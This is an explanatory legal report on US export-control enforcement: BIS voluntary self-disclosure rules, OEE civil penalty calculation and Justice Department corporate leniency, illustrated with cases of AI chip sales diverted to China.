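A proposed charging letter is private, so the company can negotiate before its customers and investors know about the allegations. Since June 2022, formal charging letters have been public as soon as they are filed. This gives a company that has disclosed a violation and wants to avoid publicity a strong reason to settle before the formal letter is filed, although the settlement also becomes public.

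A company that discloses a violation can still be referred to the Justice Department. Under a process BIS announced in 2022, a Justice Department lawyer is assigned alongside the Commerce team in the most serious disclosure cases. Disclosing to OEE can therefore bring a company to prosecutors' attention without earning it any credit from them. When he announced the process, Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, warned companies that they also had to disclose to the Justice Department to qualify for its leniency programme.

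### Three memoranda and a rule

Before 2022, BIS used one procedure for every disclosure, from mistyped forms to sales of restricted technology to weapons makers. Axelrod took office in January 2022, just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By the end of June, BIS had issued 12 new rules on exports to Russia, and he wanted to focus its limited staff on the violations most harmful to national security. His memorandum of 30 June 2022 introduced the two tracks and the 60-day answer for minor disclosures.

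Other parts of the same memorandum made disclosing a serious violation less attractive. OEE would class more cases as egregious and apply aggravating factors more uniformly. It would also end settlements in which companies neither admitted nor denied the facts, so a company that disclosed a violation and later settled would have to publicly admit its conduct. Axelrod argued that other exporters could learn from these admissions, and that companies that invest in compliance should not lose business to rivals that ignore the rules. Export Compliance Manager's *Changes to OEE enforcement policy and voluntary self disclosure calculus* (2022) predicted that the harsher approach might make companies reconsider whether and when to disclose.

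By the following spring, the number of disclosures had not changed materially, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*. The memorandum of 18 April 2023 was meant to bring in more reports of significant violations by making it riskier to stay silent. It also offered credit for successful tips about other companies. Axelrod's third memorandum, on 16 January 2024, created the abbreviated and quarterly reports so that companies and OEE would spend less time on trivial mistakes.

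Michael Huneke, a lawyer at Hughes Hubbard, likened the 2024 memorandum to big game hunting because faster handling of small cases would free OEE's staff for large ones. Axelrod encouraged that reading by calling the $300 million that the disk drive maker Seagate paid in 2023 over sales to Huawei a "down payment" compared with the cases to come.

The rule of 16 September 2024 wrote the three memoranda into the EAR. The law firm Steptoe noted in *BIS Promulgates Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies* that this gave them the force of law. A regulation is harder for a new administration to drop than a memorandum, and Axelrod spoke of "institutionalizing" the changes. BIS also said that companies would no longer have to look in several places to find out what OEE expected. The rule took effect on the day of publication, and BIS did not have to seek public comment first because ECRA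 exempts such rules from the usual procedure.

### Penalising silence

Until April 2023, a company that found a serious violation and did not disclose it lost only a penalty reduction. The law firm Dechert's *A New Risk Calculus* explains that BIS's penalty guidelines specified that failing to disclose did not count as concealment or as an aggravating factor. Managers who thought OEE was unlikely to discover the sale could rationally decide to fix the problem without telling anyone.

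The 2023 memorandum made deliberate non-disclosure of a significant violation an aggravating factor. In *The New Era of Export Enforcement*, Axelrod wrote that he wanted to "shift the risk calculus", and that a company that stayed silent ran a substantial risk of a sharply increased penalty if BIS found out. BIS called the change a clarification, but Arnold & Porter's *Non-Disclosure of Export Controls Violation May Now Constitute an “Aggravating” Factor* (2023) more accurately called it a significant shift. Axelrod based the policy on an existing factor, the quality of a company's compliance programme. However, the sentence saying that non-disclosure was not concealment stayed in BIS's guidelines for another 17 months, and a company facing a heavier penalty for silence during that time could have quoted it in its defence.

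BIS removed the contradiction in September 2024 by listing non-disclosure separately among the aggravating factors and deleting the note about concealment. The deletion does not make every undisclosed violation a case of concealment, but OEE can now argue that a particular one was. Concealment counts under the factor for wilful or reckless conduct, a more serious accusation than failing to file a report.

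BIS gave two reasons for punishing silence. A company's decision to keep quiet about a serious violation is evidence of how committed it is to compliance. Silence can also make the harm worse, because the government can sometimes limit the damage in ways that a company cannot. The second reason is persuasive for chips. A vendor that learns that its servers are in a Singapore warehouse awaiting shipment to China can stop its own deliveries, but it can't ask the local authorities to detain the goods. The argument is much weaker for a sale made four years ago, when the servers have long been running in a Chinese data centre.

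Under the current text, a company makes a deliberate decision not to disclose when it "uncovers a significant apparent violation that it has committed" and then chooses not to file. This does not cover a vendor whose customer diverted servers that the vendor had sold lawfully. A company that investigates and honestly concludes that it broke no rule also has a good argument that it is not covered, though it would be wise to record its reasons.

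Companies have an incentive not to look for violations, because a thorough audit produces findings that they must either disclose or risk being punished for hiding. When OEE assesses a compliance programme, it also considers whether the company chose not to disclose something significant that the programme had found. If managers overrule compliance staff who want to disclose, that decision could therefore count against the company twice. BIS warns companies against deliberately avoiding knowledge of violations, which it calls self-blinding, and Axelrod had already given exporters this warning in January 2024.

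### The lawyers' objections and the early results

The law firm ArentFox Schiff objected in *More Stick Than Carrot for “Significant” Export Violations* that BIS was taking the "voluntary" out of voluntary disclosure, and that neither memorandum defined the minor violations that companies could safely leave undisclosed. The 2024 rule supplied a definition, but the loose reference to section III(A) left the matter unsettled. Gibson Dunn concluded in *BIS Final Rule on Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) that BIS wanted to "tip the scales" towards disclosure, but that companies still had to weigh each case on its facts.

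BIS has offered two figures to show that the policy works. Axelrod reported in January 2024 that disclosures of potentially serious violations had risen by nearly 80 per cent in fiscal year 2023. In September, BIS reported in *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) that significant disclosures had risen by nearly 30 per cent in the 12 months after the policies were announced, compared with the 12 months before. BIS did not specify in the release which announcement it was counting from or how many disclosures it had received.

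These figures are weak evidence that penalizing nondisclosure led more companies to disclose. Fiscal year 2023 began in October 2022, so more than half of it had passed before the April memorandum. The controls on Russia had also added many rules that exporters could violate, and more violations would lead to more disclosures even if companies were no more willing to report them. To measure the policy's effect, BIS would need to know how many serious violations companies found but did not report, and it has no way to count them.

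A heavier penalty is little threat to a company that expects never to be caught, so the aggravating factor is most useful where a bank, an employee or a competitor might tell OEE. BIS penalised Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip factories, even though it had disclosed its own violations. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warned that more such penalties might lead companies to resolve violations internally rather than disclose them. BIS still charges companies that disclose, but it halved the penalty in the Bosch case of June 2026 for disclosure and cooperation, according to Holland & Knight (2026). David Peters, who now runs export enforcement at BIS, presented that settlement both as a warning and as an example of the benefits of disclosing.

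## How Commerce calculates a civil penalty

A company that discloses a serious violation may still have to pay a civil penalty. To decide how much, the Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) follows guidelines in Supplement No. 1 to Part 766 of the EAR, part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings*. BIS last rewrote them on 16 September 2024, and by June 2026 it had not amended them again. OEE works through five steps:

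1. It counts the violations it will charge.
2. It finds the value of each transaction, which determines the statutory maximum.
3. It decides whether the case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious.
4. It reads the base penalty, or starting figure, from a table with four cells.
5. It moves the base penalty up or down to reflect aggravating and mitigating factors.

The guidelines are for settlements, and BIS does not commit to following them if it litigates. A company that settles after BIS has filed a formal charging letter will usually pay more than the guidelines indicate. A company cannot insist on a settlement, or on the terms that another company got.

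### Counting the violations

A single shipment can involve several violations. An exporter that misclassifies an item may ship it without the required licence, then file shipment data with false statements about both the classification and the licence. BIS counts these as three violations. When OEE settles a case early, however, it generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction, which here is the unlicensed export.

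Ten unlicensed shipments will normally lead to ten charges. If a company repeats one honest mistake, such as a wrong classification that it copies from one shipment to the next, OEE will be "mindful" of this when it decides what to charge and whether the case is egregious. But BIS doesn't promise to treat the shipments as a single violation.

If settlement talks fail, BIS could bring 30 charges over the same ten shipments. The company has 30 days to answer, and if it doesn't, the administrative law judge treats the allegations as true. If the case is heard, the judge only recommends a decision, which the Under Secretary who heads BIS can affirm, modify or vacate. The agency that brought the charges therefore also makes the final decision on them, though the company may be able to go to federal court afterwards. Few companies will want to go through this process, so the settlement guidelines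 matter more in practice than the rules on hearings.

### Transaction value and the statutory maximum

OEE takes the value of each export from invoices, bills of lading, customs declarations and export filings. If it can't establish a value from these, it can use the market value of the goods or the economic benefit to the company. This could matter when a server maker ships a free replacement under warranty. For leased equipment, OEE generally uses the value of the lease, so the transaction value of a $5 million cluster leased for $1 million would be $1 million.

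The statutory maximum for each violation is now $374,474 or twice the transaction value, whichever is greater. Congress set the dollar amount at $300,000 in ECRA, and the government adjusts it for inflation. The current figure dates from 15 January 2025, according to BIS, but the guidelines still use the 2024 figure of $364,992 as an illustration. The amount does not seem to have increased in January 2026, since Peters (2026), the head of export enforcement at BIS, testified to a House subcommittee that February that it was approximately $374,000.

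Twice a transaction's value exceeds the fixed sum when the transaction is worth more than $187,237, so the fixed sum matters mainly for cheap items such as spare parts.

### Aggravating factors

OEE uses a list of 14 factors, lettered A to N, first to decide whether a case is egregious and then to adjust the base penalty. Factors A to D can only count against the company.

Factor A is wilful or reckless conduct. A deliberate breach is the clearest case, but gross negligence and ignoring warning signs also count. OEE considers whether the company hid what it did, whether the violation was part of a pattern, whether managers were involved, and whether the company had notice that such conduct was illegal. A chip vendor will struggle to argue that it had no notice, given how much BIS has published about diversion since May 2025.

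Factor B is awareness of the conduct, which OEE judges mainly by what managers knew. It covers both actual knowledge and what the company should have known "with the exercise of reasonable due diligence". The second test is close to the reasonable-person standard that BIS never adopted for its definition of knowledge. BIS states that the guidelines do not change that definition, so the looser test cannot make a lawful sale illegal. But if a vendor exports without a required license, even by honest mistake, OEE can seek a heavier penalty because the vendor missed red flags or other signs that a careful seller would have noticed.

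OEE also considers whether a company arranged its business to shield itself from knowledge, or whether the arrangement had a legitimate purpose but made knowledge difficult. Selling through distributors usually has a legitimate purpose, since server makers in many industries do it to reach smaller customers. A contract that forbids the distributor from telling the server maker who the end user is would look much worse.

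Factor C is harm to the aims of the export controls. OEE looks at why BIS controls the item, how sensitive it is, what restrictions apply to the recipient and whether BIS would normally refuse a licence. BIS's example of significant harm to national security is an export that could undermine US military superiority. In 2024 BIS added enabling human rights abuses to this factor, such as by helping a government monitor and persecute dissidents. An unlicensed sale of AI chips to a Chinese company is likely to weigh against the seller here, even if the seller acted innocently, because the controls are meant to keep such chips from military users. A vendor may have a somewhat better argument for chips that BIS now reviews case by case.

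Factor D is the deliberate failure to disclose a significant violation, which BIS added to the list in 2024.

### General factors

The two general factors can raise or lower a penalty. Factor E, individual characteristics, covers the company's size, experience and record. A large chip designer with its own export lawyers can't plead inexperience as a new reseller might. OEE also compares the illegal sales with the company's total sales, and may seek a larger penalty if the exports were high in volume or value. Because value already sets the base penalty, an expensive chip shipment can raise the penalty in two ways.

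When OEE calculates a penalty, it can consider a company's past export violations. Until 2024, it considered only those from the five years before the transaction. BIS removed that limit and made clear that OEE may also consider criminal resolutions short of a conviction, such as deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements. A non-prosecution agreement that a vendor signs in 2026 may therefore count against it in a civil case in 2036. OEE can also attribute the past violations of owners, directors or related parties to a company, which should make it harder for a penalised reseller to start again under another name.

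If a company buys a business and takes reasonable steps to find, correct and disclose violations the business committed before the purchase, OEE will typically not hold those violations against the buyer in a later case.

Factor F is the company's compliance programme at the time of the violation. A programme that caught the problem, stopped further shipments and led to a disclosure helps the company. A programme that existed only on paper is unlikely to help, and one whose findings managers kept quiet counts against the company.

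### Mitigating factors

Factors G to I can only count in a company's favor. Factor G, remedial response, covers what the company did once it learned of the violation. OEE asks whether the company stopped the violation at once, told senior management, looked for similar violations, improved its controls and set out to file a disclosure. Disclosure halves the ceiling on the base penalty, and it can count again under Factors F and G.

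Factor H is exceptional cooperation, such as providing overseas records, which may be a company's most useful evidence in a diversion case. Helping OEE investigate someone else also counts, as do earlier tips that led to enforcement against other parties. Agreeing to pause the statute of limitations can help too, and BIS has said that it won't treat a refusal as aggravating.

Factor I applies if BIS would probably have granted a licence had the company applied for one. It does little for a vendor that shipped advanced chips to a Chinese military supplier. It could help a vendor that overlooked the November 2026 rule and shipped to a genuine local company in Thailand, if the vendor can show that BIS would have approved that buyer.

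OEE considers Factors J to N case by case. Under Factor J, OEE generally treats several violations that stem from one error as related. If violations are unrelated, Factor K makes a larger penalty or a denial of export privileges more likely. Under Factor L, OEE can seek a smaller penalty if the company is already paying a substantial criminal penalty, or a larger one if it isn't. Factor M is the effect on future compliance by the company and by similar companies in its industry, so OEE could justify a larger penalty against one server maker partly by its effect on other server makers. Factor N is anything else OEE deems relevant.

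### When a case is egregious

The director of OEE decides whether a case is egregious. Before September 2024, the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, the director's superior, had to agree. BIS dropped that requirement because the Assistant Secretary already signs the final settlement orders. An internal panel, the Administrative Case Review Board, advises the Assistant Secretary on keeping cases consistent, but no outside body reviews the director's decision while a company negotiates.

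BIS defines an egregious case as "a particularly serious violation of the law calling for a strong enforcement response". This definition is nearly circular, so its meaning depends on the penalty factors, of which the director puts particular emphasis on wilfulness, awareness and harm (Factors A to C). All three would count against a vendor whose salesperson knew that a buyer was Chinese-owned and altered the file. Probably only harm would count against a vendor that checked ownership carefully but received forged papers. BIS does not say whether serious harm alone is enough to make a case egregious, which may be the most important question it leaves open for AI chips.

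The director must also generally give substantial weight to a fourth factor, which BIS identifies as Factor D, "individual characteristics". But in September 2024, failure to disclose became Factor D and individual characteristics became Factor E. BIS published a correction to the 2024 rule a month later but didn't fix this mistake, which was still there in June 2026.

The mistake leaves two readings. If the factor's name controls, the company's size, sophistication and record get substantial weight. If its letter controls, staying silent about a violation gets substantial weight, and could help to move a case into the egregious class. BIS probably meant the name, because it did not mention any change to this list when it explained the rule, and it made the same kind of mistake elsewhere. It still describes exceptional cooperation as going beyond the actions in Factor F, which was the remedial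 response before 2024 and is now the compliance programme. If OEE relied on the letter, a company could reasonably object, but the objection might not achieve much because the director bases the decision on all the applicable factors and could consider silence anyway.

### The base penalty

With the value and the class settled, OEE reads the base penalty for each violation from this matrix.

| | Non-egregious case | Egregious case |
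|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed | Up to half the transaction value | Up to half the statutory maximum |
| The company did not disclose | Up to the transaction value | Up to the statutory maximum |

In this example, a server maker made ten shipments, each worth $5 million, to a cloud company in Singapore without a licence, and later learned that the buyer had a Chinese parent. OEE charges ten violations. The statutory maximum for each is $10 million, twice the value of the shipment. The last column gives the ceilings under the previous guidelines, from 2016.

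| Class and disclosure | Ceiling per shipment | Ceiling for ten shipments | Ceiling for ten under the 2016 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-egregious, disclosed | $2.5 million | $25 million | $1.25 million |
| Non-egregious, not disclosed | $5 million | $50 million | $2.5 million |
| Egregious, disclosed | $5 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Egregious, not disclosed | $10 million | $100 million | $100 million |

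If the server maker discloses and the director classes the case as egregious, the ceiling is $50 million, the same as for an ordinary violation that a company did not disclose. The two ceilings are equal for any transaction above $187,237, because half of twice the transaction value is the transaction value. Disclosure still halves the ceiling if the case would have been egregious either way.

The company cannot know the class when it files. Its disclosure may also supply the evidence for a bad result, because the full narrative has to include the internal messages that show what its staff knew. An incriminating email therefore makes disclosure more valuable, by raising the penalty the company would face if caught, but also makes disclosure likely to cost more.

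An egregious finding matters far more when the goods are cheap. If the ten shipments were spare parts worth $5,000 each, the non-egregious ceilings would be $25,000 with disclosure and $50,000 without. The egregious ceilings would be about $1.9 million with disclosure and $3.7 million without, because the fixed sum replaces the transaction value. A server maker that knowingly ships fans and power supplies for smuggled servers risks a penalty far larger than the price of the parts.

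These ceilings limit only the base penalty. OEE then adjusts it for the factors and can raise it as far as the statutory maximum. In theory, the server maker that disclosed a non-egregious violation could pay more than $25 million, up to the statutory maximum of $100 million. BIS also doesn't rule out using the same fact twice, so a manager's knowledge might make the case egregious and then raise the penalty within that class. No cell in the matrix sets a minimum, and OEE can suspend or defer payment, particularly if the company cannot afford the penalty.

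### What BIS removed in 2024

The 2016 guidelines capped the base penalty in non-egregious cases at $125,000 per violation if the company had disclosed and $250,000 if it had not. BIS gave the example of a $100 million transaction, for which a company that disclosed faced a base penalty of at most $125,000, about an eighth of one per cent of the sale. BIS thought this too little to deter violations or to persuade companies to spend money on compliance. The base penalty for the same disclosed transaction can now reach $50 million.

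The ten shipments also show that the caps, oddly, made exposure depend on how an order was divided. A server maker that sent $50 million of servers in one shipment had a tenth of the exposure of one that split the same order into ten. Under the current matrix the total is the same either way, which makes more sense because the same number of chips reaches China.

A 2024 rule lowered the maximum penalties for small, undisclosed, non-egregious transactions. BIS had previously sorted these transactions into value brackets that rounded up, so a $100,000 sale had a maximum penalty of $170,000. That maximum is now $100,000. The rule raised the non-egregious maximums only for transactions above $250,000, the range where chip vendors do most of their business. For lower-value violations with few aggravating factors, BIS says it prefers to settle without payment and require the company to improve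 its compliance programme.

BIS also removed the fixed percentage reductions for mitigating factors. A first-time violator could previously get up to 25 per cent off the base penalty. BIS objected that only some mitigating factors had percentages and no aggravating factors did, so companies assumed they were entitled to a discount that other facts in the case might cancel. OEE now weighs all the factors together to set the penalty.

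The third change stopped companies from putting part of a suspended or deferred penalty towards improving their compliance programmes. BIS believed companies should pay for adequate compliance anyway. OEE can still reward improvements under the mitigating factors, but a company can't subtract the cost of those improvements from its penalty.

These changes give OEE much more discretion over large cases. A company can now quickly calculate its maximum penalty from an invoice, but it can't tell whether it will pay close to that maximum or a small fraction of it. The 2024 guidelines therefore only partly deliver the predictability and transparency that the Bureau of Industry and Security claims for them, in nearly the same terms it used for its 2016 revision. Under the old guidelines, a vendor that disclosed a non-egregious violation knew that its base penalty could not exceed $125,000 per shipment,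 and could treat that as a cost of being honest. The same vendor now has to weigh a range from nothing to several million dollars.

BIS's case for the change is still strong for chips. A vendor that earns millions on an order will hardly notice a $125,000 penalty, so a discount on that penalty gives it little reason to disclose. With the caps removed, disclosure in the ten-shipment example lowers the non-egregious ceiling by $25 million instead of $1.25 million. It is less clear whether a large but uncertain discount is more persuasive to companies than a small, certain one, and BIS offered no evidence on this when it changed the rule.

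### Proposals to raise the maximum

The Trump administration wants higher penalties. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in March 2025 that fines would rise substantially, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect 'Dramatic Increase' in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says* (2025). In his February 2026 testimony, Peters asked Congress to change the law, arguing that the maximum penalties under ECRA "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He did not propose a figure, but compared the $374,000 with the roughly $1.2 million the government can seek for each violation of the arms export rules.

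The comparison is less informative for AI chips than for other goods. For the $5 million shipments in the example, the fixed sum is irrelevant because twice the value is $10 million. Peters had a better illustration in the Applied Materials settlement, where BIS had already reached the maximum penalty. He also told the subcommittee that his unit brought in $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures in fiscal year 2025, on funding of $87 million. Those sums include criminal cases, so they do not show how much the civil formula raises.

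A bill from Representative Keith Self, the ECRA Penalty Increase Act, would do what Peters asked by raising the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025). Self's office presents this as an increase from $300,000, the figure in the statute, but inflation adjustments have already raised that figure, so the fixed sum would slightly more than triple.

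The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, H.R. 5853, by 44 votes to 0 on 22 April 2026 (*Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). Senators John Kennedy, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2026), on 24 June. The Senate bill has the same figures and would apply only to violations committed on or after the day it becomes law. In September 2026, *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the think tank CSIS, still described legislation that could raise fines as pending. It also notes that government training and outreach for exporters have slowed while penalties have risen, which weakens the argument that higher fines alone will produce better compliance.

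The bill would raise only the egregious ceilings in the matrix, because BIS ties those to the statutory maximum and the non-egregious ones to the transaction value. Unless BIS also rewrote its guidelines, the server maker's ceilings would stay at $25 million and $50 million in a non-egregious case and double to $100 million and $200 million in an egregious one. Disclosure would therefore save more money in egregious cases. But a company that disclosed an egregious violation would face a ceiling twice as high as a company that did not disclose a non-egregious one. Today those two ceilings are equal. The director's decision on whether a case is egregious, already the least predictable step in the calculation, would matter even more.

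On the same day, the committee voted 44 to 0 for another bill, H.R. 8202, which would give the government ten years to bring export control cases. Under the bill, if a vendor had repeated the same mistake for years, OEE could charge it for shipments made well before the five-year period that OEE now recommends reviewing.

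## How the Justice Department treats a company that discloses

Unlike Commerce, prosecutors must always prove wilfulness, but the person who acted wilfully does not have to be an executive. Under US law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, so one salesperson who hides a buyer's Chinese parent company can expose a server maker to criminal charges. Since 10 March 2026, prosecutors have used the Corporate Enforcement Policy to decide what a company gains by disclosing such a crime.

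The policy grew out of a 2016 pilot programme for foreign bribery cases. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) describes how the department's Criminal Division extended the approach to all its cases in 2023. In May 2025 the division replaced its presumption against prosecuting qualifying companies with a firm commitment not to prosecute them. The 2026 policy closely follows the May 2025 text and also covers NSD's export cases.

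### Three possible outcomes

The table follows the Justice Department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, except for the limit on reductions in Part III, which comes from A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*. Remediation means fixing what allowed the crime to happen. A monitor is an outsider whom the company pays to check its compliance and report to prosecutors.

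| Part | Which companies | Outcome | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Those that disclosed voluntarily, cooperated fully and remediated in time, with no aggravating circumstances | Declination | None, but the company gives up its profits and compensates any victims |
| II | Those that cooperated fully and remediated in time, but whose good-faith report did not qualify or whose conduct had aggravating factors | Non-prosecution agreement of under three years, with no monitor | 50 to 75 per cent off the low end of the fine range |
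| III | All others | Prosecutors decide | At most 50 per cent off |

A declination spares a company a conviction and a criminal fine, but it is public and does not bind Commerce. Clyde & Co's *DOJ National Security Division issues first declination under new Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) reports that Bosch, the company in that case, gave up millions of dollars in profits in addition to paying BIS.

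Part II covers companies that tried to disclose but fell short, for example by disclosing too late, and companies that disclosed properly but whose conduct was too serious for a declination. Either group can lose the promise of a non-prosecution agreement if there are "particularly egregious or multiple aggravating circumstances", as quoted in Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

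In 2025 the Criminal Division gave every Part II company 75 per cent off. The new range starts at 50 per cent, which is also the most a company can get under Part III. A company that disclosed slightly too late could therefore get the same percentage as one that cooperated only after getting caught. However, Andrews and colleagues found that no company that settled a foreign bribery case under the 2023 policy without a timely, voluntary disclosure received the full 50 per cent. The aviation company AAR and the chemical maker Albemarle each got 45 per cent.

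### What counts as a voluntary disclosure

The definition in the policy's appendix has five conditions, and a chip vendor could fail any of them. The law firm Epstein Becker Green quotes the definition, and HeplerBroom's *New Comprehensive Justice Department Corporate Enforcement Policy* lists the same conditions.

| Condition | How a vendor could fail it |
|---|---|
| The company discloses in good faith to the appropriate part of the Justice Department. | It tells only a regulator such as BIS. |
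| The department does not already know of the misconduct. | A former employee has told prosecutors about the shipments. |
| The company had no earlier obligation to disclose the misconduct to the department. | It signed a settlement with prosecutors that requires it to report new violations. |
| It discloses before there is an imminent threat of disclosure or a government investigation. | It knows that a newspaper is about to publish the story. |
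| It discloses reasonably promptly after becoming aware of the misconduct. | It has had the evidence for nine months. |

The Justice Department is stricter than Commerce about what the government may already know when a company discloses. Because the FBI is part of the department, a tip to the FBI may disqualify a later disclosure to prosecutors even if nobody has opened an inquiry.

The company must prove that it acted promptly, and the department sets no general deadline. Andrews and colleagues cite a Justice Department official who said in 2023 that prosecutors had accepted most disclosures made within about six months. Albemarle waited about nine months, and prosecutors found that too slow. Both examples come from bribery cases. NSD may well expect a faster report if the servers are still in a warehouse in Singapore, where the government might be able to stop them. Companies do not need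 to finish an internal investigation before they disclose. If an employee has reported the crime to both the company and the department, a separate exception gives the company 120 days to disclose.

HeplerBroom's summary is slightly misleading about existing obligations. It refers to a duty to disclose to "the Government", but the policy's wording is "to the Department". The difference matters to a vendor that must correct a statement in a licence application, because it has to make that correction to Commerce. Under the policy's wording, the vendor's disclosure to prosecutors of any crime behind the false statement can still count as voluntary.

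### Full cooperation and remediation

The Justice Department's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, the May 2025 model for the current policy, defines full cooperation. A company starts with no credit and has to earn it. It must give prosecutors all the relevant, non-privileged facts it knows and link each fact to its source instead of giving a general account. It must also identify everyone involved, including customers, competitors and agents. A server maker that wants a declination for its own crime therefore has to identify the distributor that helped commit it.

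The company must volunteer facts that prosecutors haven't asked for and point them to evidence it does not hold, which for a chip vendor could be a freight forwarder's delivery records. It must preserve documents, disclose those held abroad, and make current and, where possible, former employees available for interviews. If it believes foreign law prevents it from disclosing something, it must prove this and suggest a legal alternative. That could be a heavy burden for a vendor with an office in China, where data laws restrict what companies may give to foreign authorities.

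Prosecutors can also ask the company to delay an interview that might interfere with their investigation. A server maker that has just discovered a crime will probably want to confront its distributor immediately, but the call could prompt the distributor to destroy evidence. A company that makes the call after prosecutors have asked it to wait may lose cooperation credit.

In its 2026 policy, the department adds that it will consider a company's size, sophistication and financial condition when judging cooperation. A reseller with 12 employees shouldn't have to match the forensic work of a large chip designer.

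Remediation starts with finding out why the crime happened. The company then has to build an effective compliance programme, keep proper business records, discipline those responsible (including managers who failed to supervise) and do whatever else is needed to prevent a repeat. A company would probably fail this test if it fired the salesperson but kept the sales director who had ignored the warnings, or if it let staff go on negotiating with distributors in self-deleting messages. Albemarle dismissed 11 employees, withheld bonuses from 16 and stopped using sales agents, but did not receive the maximum reduction.

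### Aggravating circumstances

A company that meets every condition so far can still lose its right to a declination because of the nature and seriousness of the offence, how egregious or widespread the misconduct was within the company, how much harm it caused, or the company's criminal record. If any of these weighs against the company, prosecutors no longer have to recommend a declination, but they can still do so after balancing that factor against the company's disclosure, cooperation and remediation.

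Only the rule on criminal records is precise. Andrews and colleagues explain that it counts any criminal adjudication or resolution from the past five years, and older ones if they were for similar misconduct. The May 2025 policy counted only those for similar misconduct by the same entity within five years. A civil penalty from BIS isn't a criminal resolution, so a vendor that has paid one could still qualify for a declination.

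The other circumstances are matters of judgement. In a 2016 bribery case, General Cable disclosed, cooperated and remediated but did not get a declination, because senior executives had knowingly failed to put controls in place, and the resulting bribery spanned at least five countries and ten years. A vendor is in a much better position if one salesperson deceived its compliance department about one customer, but the severity of the harm may still count against it. Thousands of advanced chips in a Chinese military supplier's data centre would be serious harm even if only one employee was to blame.

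### How prosecutors arrive at a fine

The reductions in Part II apply to the fine range under the US Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges consult when sentencing. Suppose a server maker sold $50 million of servers without a licence to a cloud company in Singapore, at a profit of $10 million. One of the server maker's salespeople knew that the buyer had a Chinese parent. The server maker reported the crime in good faith, but only after a journalist had called, so its disclosure is a near miss. It cooperated fully and remediated in time.

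Under the Guidelines' ordinary method for companies, the fine would work out as follows:

1. The base fine is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offence, the company's gain, and the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Here the largest is the $10 million gain.
2. The culpability score starts at five points. It goes up if senior managers took part or the company obstructed the investigation, and down for an effective compliance programme or cooperation. The server maker cooperated and accepted responsibility, which takes off two points and leaves three.
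3. Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier. For three points they are 0.6 and 1.2, so the fine range is $6 million to $12 million.
4. The near-miss reduction is 50 to 75 per cent off the low end of $6 million. The company pays between $1.5 million and $3 million.

If the head of sales had taken part and the company had at least 200 employees, the score would rise by three points, and both the range and the fine would double. Prosecutors might also treat the executive's involvement as an aggravating circumstance. Prompt reporting lowers the score by five points instead of two. If a company disclosed in time but ended up in Part II because of its conduct, its reduction would therefore apply to a lower range.

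This method does not cover export offences. It applies only to offences listed in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Applicability of Fine Guidelines* (2013). The list includes fraud, bribery, money laundering and tax crimes, but nothing from the national defence part of the Guidelines, which contains the export control guideline. For unlisted offences, the Commission's *Determining the Fine for Other Counts* (2007) directs judges to two general sentencing statutes. Judges then weigh considerations such as the seriousness of the crime, deterrence and the company's ability to pay, without a formula. If prosecutors also charged the server maker with money laundering, this method would apply to that charge but not to the export charges.

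An export crime on its own therefore has no "low end" of a Guidelines range from which to take 50 or 75 per cent. Steptoe's account of how the policy applies to export cases describes reductions from the applicable Guidelines range without mentioning this problem. The most likely explanation for the policy's wording is that the department kept language the Criminal Division had written for fraud and bribery.

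Prosecutors and the company have to agree on a starting point for the fine. If they borrow the ordinary method, the server maker pays $1.5 million to $3 million. The legal maximum is the greater of $1 million per violation and twice the company's gain, which is $20 million here if it made ten illegal shipments. The same percentage reductions applied to the maximum would produce a fine of $5 million to $10 million. Since a non-prosecution agreement normally doesn't go before a judge for sentencing, no court is likely to decide which method is right.

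### What NSD offered before 2026

The Justice Department's National Security Division published its own disclosure policy in 2016 and revised it in 2019, 2023 and 2024. Covington's *DOJ Issues New Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies* (2023) explains that the 2023 revision followed a September 2022 instruction from the Deputy Attorney General. Under minimum standards set by the same instruction, prosecutors would not seek a guilty plea from a company that disclosed, cooperated and remediated, unless there were aggravating factors.

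NSD went somewhat further than the minimum. According to Steptoe, a company that met its conditions could expect a non-prosecution agreement without a criminal fine. NSD could also decline to prosecute, but didn't promise to. Aggravating factors could lead to a harsher outcome if they were present "to a substantial degree", a phrase NSD never explained. Its examples of factors that posed a greater threat to national security included exporting especially sensitive items and selling to end users of heightened concern. An illegal sale of AI chips to a Chinese military supplier would fit both. The 2024 revision added terms for companies that buy other companies.

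The current policy is more generous to companies that satisfy every condition, because they now get a declination. It could be worse for a company with one moderately serious aggravating factor. Under the old policy, that company could argue that the factor was not present to a substantial degree and keep its agreement without a fine. Now it may fall under Part II, where it gets a similar agreement but pays a fine of 25 to 50 per cent of the low end of whatever range prosecutors use.

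### Should export crimes get less leniency?

The Justice Department argues that a single policy makes companies more likely to come forward because they know what will happen. In its announcement, it also argued that corporate disclosures help prosecutors reach the guilty individuals quickly. The earlier arrangement did make outcomes hard to predict, since the same scheme could involve both fraud and illegal exports, and the benefit of disclosing it depended partly on which office took the case.

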